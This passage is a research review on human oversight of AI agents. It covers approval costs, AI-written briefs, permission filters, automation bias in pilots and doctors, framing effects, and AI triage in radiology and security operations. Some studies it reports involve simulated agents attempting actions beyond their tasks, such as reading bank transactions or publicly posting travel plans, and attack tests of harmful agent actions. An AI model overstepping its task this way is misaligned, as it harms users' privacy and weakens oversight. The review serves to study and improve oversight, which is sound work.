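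For example, suppose an error takes 20 seconds to find on average and a bad approval does harm equivalent to 100 minutes of the approver's time. If 10% of briefs are wrong, the approver should spend 68 seconds checking each one. If only 1% are wrong, 22 seconds is enough, which saves 46 seconds, but the approver still lets through an error on 0.33% of requests in both cases. If 10% of briefs are wrong but an error takes only 10 seconds to find, perhaps because each claim links to its log line, the best checking time falls from 68 seconds to 41 and the errors that get through fall to 0.17% of requests. In this example, easier checking improves both speed and safety, while greater accuracy improves only speed until the brief is so accurate that checking it is no longer worth the time.

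Trusting the briefs too much does the most damage. If the approver believes that 1% of briefs are wrong when 10% are, they check for 22 seconds and let through errors on 3.3% of requests, ten times as many as they should. They save 46 seconds per request but lose about 180 seconds to the extra errors. A brief that looks more trustworthy without being easier to check could cause this.

No one has tested these predictions on human approvers. Lijo instead tested AI reviewers, which checked AI-written financial briefs with nine figures each. In one condition, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure, but Lijo told the reviewers that only 3% did. They looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when they were given the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Telling them to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The result is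 mainly relevant to companies that have one AI system check another's briefs before a person sees them.

Reviewing AI drafts also limits how much time they can save. GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models, includes jobs that take an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, but an expert needs 109 minutes to review it. Lijo calculates that if someone reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. OpenAI announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, but that figure counts only the model's time.

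Even a well-organized brief depends on software to select the relevant evidence. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw only correct ledger statements. In a separate test on 120 harmful actions, the software behind the ledger identified 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Suppose, as a worst case, that approvers approved all 13 actions the software failed to identify and refused the other 107 at the rate volunteers did with the ledger. They would then approve 32.4% of bad requests, nearly the same as the 32.5% that volunteers approved with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues call for a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries, which would show how close approvers come to this worst case.

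### Filters and standing rules

Briefs shorten each review, and filters reduce the number of reviews. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding which actions need a person's approval. In the study, 113 people in the US who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

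One group approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let eight actions through and escalated 10, including all seven that went too far. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model escalates some | User's own rules |
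|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The AI filter reduced the number of requests participants had to review by 44%, but reduced their total review time by only 16%. They spent about 8 seconds per request when they reviewed every request and 12 seconds when the model filtered some out. The model had presumably removed the easy cases, so a company that uses a filter will see approval time fall by a smaller percentage than the number of requests.

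The filter never let an excessive action through by itself; participants approved every one that went ahead in that group. Yan set the model's decisions before the study, so a perfect record on seven scripted actions is weak evidence of how often a filter would miss something in practice. For the system of rules, Yan also built a classifier that identifies what each of an agent's tools can do, such as spend money or delete files. In tests with simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

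The rules gave the weakest protection, even though their purpose was to let people set firm limits. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions carried out in this group went ahead automatically. The assistant didn't need any of the private information it tried to read, so it could still have done its tasks if people had chosen "never" for that category, but only 10 of 35 did. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

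Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They saw only requests that their own rules had sent back to them, so the groups weren't judging comparable requests. People who wrote "ask" may also have felt that being asked was itself the safeguard. Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended, but even in the original random sample, that group blocked 25 percentage points fewer excessive actions than the group asked to approve every action.

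An excessive action in this study also isn't necessarily harmful. One of the seven excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many travellers would be glad of. Excluding that call, people still approved 32% of excessive actions when they had to decide on every action, 40% with the AI filter and 61% with their own rules. The assistant and its purchases were simulated, so nothing real was at stake.

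A filter can also refuse actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger's software on two small AI agents, blocking every action that it flagged or couldn't judge. The agents carried out harmful actions in 13 of 240 attacks, down from 110, and still completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. But one agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks when part of its record was missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software should send cases it can't judge to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. Approvers would then spend their time on the requests where they can help most, although those may also be the slowest to review.

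### How often to ask

The remaining choice is when to interrupt a multi-step task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou and colleagues model how often an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its progress. They compare their approach with the strategy they describe as dominant in current agents, in which the agent works from start to finish and the user inspects only the result. Asking less often means fewer interruptions, but an early mistake can then spoil everything that follows.

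A simplified calculation, not Zhou and colleagues' own model, shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 12 steps of 30 seconds each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. The user takes 20 seconds to confirm and always catches any mistake, after which the agent repeats everything since the last confirmation. A stretch of *k* steps between confirmations then takes an average of (30*k* + 20)/0.95ᵏ seconds, including repeats.

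| Agent asks | Expected total time | User's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10.5 min | 4.2 min |
| After every third step | 8.6 min | 1.6 min |
| Only at the end | 11.7 min | 0.6 min |

Asking after every third step finishes the task soonest, but asking only at the end takes the least of the user's time. A person who supervises one agent and wants the result quickly should therefore be asked more often than an approver shared among twenty agents. In practice, checking 12 steps takes longer than checking three, so waiting until the end is less attractive than it looks in the table.

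The calculation assumes that the agent can undo a bad step and try again. This holds for a draft or a spreadsheet, but the agent can't take back the invoices once it has sent them to the auditor. It has to ask before sending them, even if the user confirmed its progress a moment earlier.

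## Experiments on whether AI recommendations displace human judgement

When the AI system's advice is right, an analyst's agreement with it could reflect either justified trust or automation bias. To tell these apart, experimenters make some of the advice wrong, give people other evidence that contradicts it, and count how often they follow the wrong advice anyway.

### Students in a flight simulator

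The method comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes one such experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred on the screen while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had 10 seconds to press the matching button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

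Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Yet these students estimated, on average, that only 82% of the aid's recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94%.

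The aid still raised the average score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. On the 88 events it handled properly, students averaged 83 correct responses with the aid and 72 without it, a gain of 0.13 per event. On the other 12, they averaged 5.6 with the aid and 11.8 without it, a loss of 0.52 per event. If students behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would lower the average score once it was wrong on more than about 20% of events. The estimate is rough, partly because the scoring was more lenient on some of the 12 events. It also counts every event equally, while an approval requirement exists mainly for cases where the AI system is wrong.

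### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts might do better than these students, who were beginners with several things to do at once. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

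| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. In a study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI help.

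In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested experts under time pressure. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model that was highly accurate on only about half the images. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

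The AI model's advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate reaches that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold alone followed the AI model's advice to the wrong side. In 29 assessments, the advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The difference of nine could be due to chance.

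Experts made 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Across all the images, Rosbach and colleagues estimate that the AI prediction had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Ignoring the constant term in their model, an expert who would have said 15% alone and then saw a prediction of 40% would answer about 25% without the countdown and 27% with it. Hurrying therefore had a fairly small effect on average, although 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate increase in harmful switches. A countdown may also feel different from a long queue of patients.

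*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that meaningless AI labels influenced physicians' treatment decisions even though the physicians learned the outcome after each one. The 105 physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, each saw 60 fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as more effective in the first group.

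Following the labels helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. The same could happen to an approver who refuses the requests that an AI marks as dangerous and never learns which of them were harmless. However, the physicians knew only the patients' labels and outcomes, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first.

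In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically. They said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds worked only 5% of the time.

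The physicians had no time pressure, with roughly seven minutes planned per patient, and the unsafe doses were extreme. They had also decided on their own dose before they saw the recommendation. Eye-tracking data from half of them suggest that they recognized the bad advice from what they already knew. They looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor. An approver who is seeing a request for the first time, with 30 seconds to answer, hasn't formed a judgement to compare with the AI system's recommendation.

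These differences probably explain much of the gap between the mammogram and intensive care results. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is lower than either, but it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI model was right, so wrong advice must have swayed people more than 7% of the time. Of these experiments with doctors, only theirs compared the same people with and without a time limit.

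### Wording, options and defaults

An AI system can influence an approver through its wording, even if it recommends nothing. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described one response as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same response as certain to let 400 people die, only 22% chose it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of many experiments that found such wording had moderate effects.

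Reading more may make people less easily swayed by wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening as many information cards as they wanted. The wording shifted choices by 19 percentage points among students who opened at most one card, but made no clear difference among those who opened more. However, students who open more cards may be more careful to begin with, and each topic appeared with only one wording, so some of the 19 points may come from the topics. If reading more does protect people, an approver who reads a brief and none of the logs is probably more easily swayed by the brief's wording than one who reads both.

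The wording can also affect the AI system that writes the brief. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave language models 6,644 high-stakes cases, each described once as gains and once as losses, with the same probabilities. The advice changed category in 32% of cases. In about nine in ten of those, the loss wording made the advice more cautious, moving it from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". A monitoring tool that reports a 10% chance of losing a server might lead to a different recommendation from one that reports a 90% chance of keeping it. A company could check for this automatically by running each request with both wordings and marking those where the recommendations differ.

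The way options are presented also affects what people choose, though the best-known evidence comes from the general public, not trained approvers. In an online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when the form assumed they weren't donors and let them change it, compared with 82% when it assumed they were and 79% when there was no default. In elections, candidates tend to gain a few votes from being listed first on the ballot. An approval screen with "approve" already selected, or always at the top, could add approvals in the same way. Requiring an active choice is an easy fix for the default. Shuffling the buttons is a less attractive fix for the order because it would slow down approvers who have learned where each one is.

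Making one answer take more effort than the other can have a similar effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens could have this problem. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written reason, the form favours approval even when the brief is neutral. Asking for a short reason for both answers would remove the imbalance but add several seconds to every request.

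### Whether a second person helps

Skitka also compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs who shared one automated aid. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and a second person made no significant difference to either number.

The experiment found no effect, but probably not because it was too small. If a person follows a wrong recommendation about 54% of the time (3.25 out of 6), and two people err independently, both would follow it only 29% of the time. Pairs in which either member could stop the mistake would then have followed about 1.8 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large. The pairs' errors seem to have been mostly shared, as when several approvers read the same misleading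 brief.

The second person in the experiment had to work through 75 multiplication problems and couldn't press the response buttons, so an approver with no other task and a real power to refuse might do better. Pairs of professional pilots in a companion NASA experiment also showed automation bias, but that experiment had no solo pilots for comparison, so the best-known finding about crews comes from students.

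One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts a similar effect for approvers who share responsibility equally. Combining several people's answers also doesn't necessarily remove a slant in what they all read. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which studies how language models change the framing of texts they summarize, cites evidence that altered headlines can influence a group's collective decision.

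Holding people accountable for their performance also seems to have limited effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures, and holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A company that wants to know what its approvers checked should therefore log which evidence they open instead of asking them afterwards.

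### What the remedies cost

Teaching students about the two kinds of error was the only measure that clearly helped in Skitka's crew experiment. Students who received this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every recommendation had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Training adds no time per request beyond any extra checking it leads to. But students trained about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, so training can't be the only safeguard.

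Another remedy is to have approvers record their own answer before they see the AI system's. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. A review done this way takes roughly as long as an unaided one. In Worledge and colleagues' court experiment, answering alone first would have eliminated the 12 seconds per requirement that the assistant saved, and students would have needed extra time to compare the two answers. A company could limit this remedy to irreversible actions or to a random sample of requests. It could also use the sample to measure how often the recommendation changes people's minds.

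In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to force online participants to think about AI advice. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they got a recommendation with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, which matters if approvers can switch them off.

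A forced pause can delay requests by far more than its own length. In the shared queue described earlier, with four approvers, 1.6 requests a minute and 2-minute reviews, adding 10 seconds to every review would roughly double the average wait, from 89 seconds to 176. Adding 30 seconds would use up all of the approvers' time, and the queue would grow without limit. Letting approvers work on another request during the pause would defeat its purpose. Forced pauses are therefore best suited to teams with plenty of spare capacity, or to the few requests where a mistake would be hard to undo.

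A brief can also present the evidence without a recommendation. Hossain and colleagues' ledger did this and more than halved bad approvals compared with a short description, but it took about 17 seconds longer. Adding an explanation to a recommendation isn't an adequate substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Links to the evidence help only if approvers open them, and Mitchell and colleagues say that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

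Adding a second adviser to argue the other side improved people's accuracy in at least one experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read. They got 74% right with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 84% with two advisers on opposite sides, in exchanges that were about a third shorter. However, the advisers were human, and participants could question them over several rounds. An approver with 30 seconds might have time to read two short briefs but not to ask questions.

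The last remedy is to show how uncertain the advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on those.

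Approvers can read a coloured light in a second or two, so this remedy adds the least time per request, unless a red light prompts a full check. The light is also partly a second opinion, because other models produced the ratings. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so its results don't show the effect of either alone. If all the models missed the same error, the light would be green on a bad recommendation, and approvers would probably check it even less than without the light.

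### Good advice that people reject

People also make mistakes by ignoring AI advice. The intensive care physicians who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations also stopped 29% of safe ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept them. So the experience that helps people resist wrong advice may also lead them to resist good advice.

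*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and took 519 seconds per case, while those without it scored 74% and took 565 seconds. Both differences could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so giving people access to a good adviser evidently doesn't guarantee that they use it well.

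Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying AI-prepared assessments of their patients. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who received the assessments from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The result is reassuring because it comes from real consultations, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached anyway. Showing that the doctors decided independently would require cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

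The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average person with help ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI help did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI, where people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

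These averages cover very different tasks, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation that other features of those experiments may explain. It is consistent with giving each approver something separate to verify instead of asking them to redo the AI system's whole analysis.

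An approver who lowers a better AI system's average performance can still be worth keeping. Most of these experiments measure average performance, but approval is supposed to prevent rare and serious mistakes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. An approver stops eight of the bad ones but also blocks 30 good ones. Without the approver, 99% of the actions are handled correctly, and with the approver only 96.8% are. Leaving aside the time they spend, the approver is still worth having if a bad action does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a good one.

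## Operating records of AI triage in radiology and network security

Hospitals and security teams already use AI triage, and their records show how much it reduces waiting in practice. Radiology has the better records because hospital computers log the times of scans and reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 triage products for medical images, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025).

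### How a scan moves up the worklist

Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive, so a patient with bleeding in the brain may wait behind 20 people with ordinary headaches. Triage software automatically receives each new scan, checks it for one condition, such as a bleed or a blood clot in the lung, and flags scans that appear to show it. A flagged scan moves up the list or triggers a message on the radiologist's screen. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that works this way. A radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not, and writes the report.

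Moving urgent scans up the worklist seems to reduce waiting times more than sending alerts about them. Health Imaging reports that at a medical centre in Dallas, pop-up alerts about suspected brain bleeds had no effect on waiting times, while reordering the worklist cut the average wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01. A busy radiologist can ignore a pop-up, but will normally open whichever scan comes next. A company that adds alerts to its approval queue without reordering it might similarly see no reduction in waiting times.

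*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* gives the reported accuracy of a widely studied Aidoc product. It flags 89% to 95% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 1% to 6% of scans without a bleed. At these rates, 5 to 11 of every 100 patients with a bleed stay in the ordinary queue.

### Turnaround before and after

Most studies compare turnaround times, from the end of the scan to the report, before and after a hospital installs AI triage software. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, using 11,252 scans for lung clots at the University of Chicago. For patients who had a clot, the average turnaround during working hours fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7, a drop of 22 minutes (95% interval 6 to 39). At night, at weekends and on holidays, it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, which could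 be due to chance.

The slowest reports improved the most. Before the software was introduced, one in 40 patients with a clot waited over 7 hours for a report during working hours. Afterwards, one in 40 waited over 3.3 hours. The average saving of 22 minutes doesn't show this improvement, which matters because the longest waits are the most likely to exceed the time available for a decision.

The comparison has weaknesses. The period with the software ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, so it mostly coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed turnaround times by itself. Staff also typed in the scan times by hand, and the researchers had to discard 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the records showed the report finished before the scan. Some of the remaining times were probably wrong in less obvious ways.

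Results at other hospitals vary widely. The table lists Thompson and colleagues' results, two results they cite, the Dallas result, and others from *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* and Radiology Business' *Real-world use of AI algorithm for collapsed lung cuts radiologist reporting times*. Some figures are medians and others are averages, so small differences between rows mean little.

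| Scans | Minutes before | Minutes after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clots found by chance | 7,772 | 148 | Thompson and colleagues |
| Brain bleeds moved from routine to urgent | 512 | 19 | *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* |
| Collapsed lungs | 186 | 100 | Radiology Business |
| Lung clots, Chicago, working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | Thompson and colleagues |
| Emergency imaging | 67 | 59 | *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* |
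| Lung clots, another hospital | 52.1 | 44.0 (possibly chance) | Thompson and colleagues |
| Lung clots, Chicago, other hours | 44.8 | 42.0 (possibly chance) | Thompson and colleagues |
| Brain bleeds, waiting time only | 15.75 | 12.01 | Health Imaging |

The savings are largest where scans used to wait longest. The time in the first row is so long (7,772 minutes, or more than five days) because these patients had been scanned for some other reason and nobody was looking for a clot. But a long wait doesn't guarantee a benefit. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of clots found incidentally that showed no significant change, and a study of suspected clots in which the 7-minute saving could easily have been due to chance.

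A faster report helps only if treatment also starts sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study of strokes caused by a blocked artery. Software use was associated with alerting the treatment team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure 23 minutes sooner. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of similar software at four Houston-area hospitals, which switched it on in random order. The time from a patient's arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes. A randomized trial is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and this smaller figure is probably the safer one to rely on.

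### Faster waiting or faster reading

Reordering scans can't shorten the time a radiologist takes to read them. In one case reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), a patient's scan that the software had moved up the list waited 6.7 minutes, and the radiologist then took 17.2 minutes to read it. A perfect ranking could have saved at most another 6.7 minutes.

When scans wait much longer than they take to read, ranking them can account for nearly all the time saved. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes a study by Nam and colleagues in which AI ranking cut the time to report critical chest X-rays from about 56 minutes to 11. Reading time per film fell only from 23.5 seconds to 20.5.

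In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported on the same films with software that both ranked the films and drafted the reports. The median time from opening a film to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds overall, from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for films that the software classed as normal, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 minutes for the 28 critical films.

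The time per film fell least where a mistake would matter most, which may be a good sign because it suggests that the radiologists still slowed down for difficult films. They also removed at least one of the software's suggested findings in 47% of films, so they weren't accepting every draft unread. But in only 3% of films, they added a finding that the software had missed. The study didn't assess accuracy, so this low figure could mean either that the software missed very little or that the radiologists rarely looked beyond its suggestions. Including test films whose drafts deliberately omit an obvious abnormality would help show which explanation is right.

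Average turnaround in the study fell from 876 minutes in the first session, without the AI tools, to 82 in the second, with them. Turnaround was measured from the start of the radiologist's session, not from the patient's X-ray. Each radiologist read about 130 films on average, which is roughly a day's work at a few minutes each, so the first session's average of more than 14 hours presumably includes long periods when nobody was reading. The ranking explains only part of the improvement. Critical films took 81% as long as the average film in the first session and 51% as long in the second. Applied to the first session's times, that change would have cut the turnaround for critical films from 711 minutes to about 440, but it actually fell to 42. The radiologists always used the AI tools second, on films they had already read.

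### When reordering saves time

FDA researchers have used queueing theory to explain why the results differ so much. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models a clinic with one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan. One patient in 10 has the disease. The software flags 95% of these patients and wrongly flags 11% of the others. The radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan to read a flagged one.

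The paper estimates that the triage software saves about 2 minutes per diseased patient if the radiologist is busy 30% of the time. For a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the text puts the saving at about an hour, but this must be a mistake, because the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes. A chart gives 36 minutes, which fits the paper's formulas. Ranking saves little time for a team that isn't busy, and adding a second radiologist makes it less useful.

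The Chicago study tested this kind of model against real records. Scans arrived about every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Using these and other figures, the model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. The observed savings were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, although the observed savings are imprecise. The records didn't show how many radiologists were available, so the researchers ran the model with two to five, which made a close match somewhat easier to get. Even so, a company could use the same method to estimate how much time ranking would save before it buys a triage system for approvals. It would need to know how often requests arrive, how long reviews take and how many approvers are on duty.

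### The patient the software misses

If the software misses a patient's bleed or clot, that patient waits behind everyone it flags, including the false alarms. The formulas in Thompson and colleagues' 2023 paper give an average wait in the busy clinic of about 2 minutes for flagged patients and 49 minutes for everyone else, compared with 40 minutes for all patients without the software. A missed patient therefore waits about 9 minutes longer, on average, than they would without it.

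In this model, the software is still clearly worth having for the disease it targets. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, 950 wait 38 minutes less and 50 wait 9 minutes more. The paper cites evidence from stroke care that about 4 in 100 patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment begins. If that relationship is linear and every minute saved in the queue makes treatment start a minute sooner, about 94 of the 1,000 patients would end up with less disability and about one with more.

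In Chicago, patients whose lung clots the software missed probably waited about as long as they would have before it was installed, but did not get the 22-minute saving. Lung-clot scans were a small share of everything the same radiologists read, and the software flagged a minority of them, so well under 1% of all scans could jump the queue. The risk of delay for missed patients grows as the software flags more scans, or as a hospital installs more products that each prioritize a different condition.

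Mastrianni and colleagues model that situation with brain scans. They again assume one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, but each reading takes 30 minutes. At the setting that saves the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with a type of bleed that the clinic has no software to detect wait up to 15 minutes longer. If the clinic adjusts the software to flag scans much more freely, that delay grows to about 50 minutes. Adding a product for this type of bleed solves the problem for those patients, but patients with a third urgent condition that neither product covers wait much longer than before.

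No hospital data yet confirm these delays, because researchers would need to know every condition in the queue and when each scan arrived. But similar delays could occur in an approval queue. A triage system trained to recognize ransomware, which locks up a victim's files, would move a request to stop someone from secretly copying files down the queue. One safeguard would be to move any request to the front once it has waited a set time, whatever its rank, so that a misjudged request isn't delayed indefinitely.

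### From alert to containment

A network analyst's queue resembles a radiologist's worklist, except that the intruder can do more damage while the request waits. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an analyst opens it, rules out a false alarm, and traces which machines and accounts are involved. Someone then approves containment, such as disconnecting a machine or locking an account. Removing the intruder's tools, restoring files and writing the report can then take days. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), a post on a community blog, describes an old industry target of 1 minute to detect an intruder, 10 to investigate and 60 to remediate.

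Microsoft sells analysts an AI assistant, Security Copilot, which summarizes incidents, explains suspicious scripts, suggests responses and drafts reports. In January 2024, the company's economists reported a randomized trial in which experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant. The participants worked on prepared tasks in a test environment rather than on live incidents.

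*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), by Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu, examines real operations. Companies that adopted the AI assistant had a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident. The researchers note that unobserved differences between companies could explain some of this. For example, a company that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring analysts or fixing its procedures.

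Neither study measured how long approval took. Suppose an incident takes 5 hours to resolve, including 8 minutes between the request to disconnect a server and the answer. Cutting the resolution time by 30% would save 90 minutes, but all of that could come from writing the report faster, long after the server went offline. Cutting the 8 minutes to 2 would shorten the resolution time by only 2%, but it might stop the intruder from reaching the backups. A company that wants to speed up approval should record when each request arrives, when someone opens it, when they answer and when the action takes effect.

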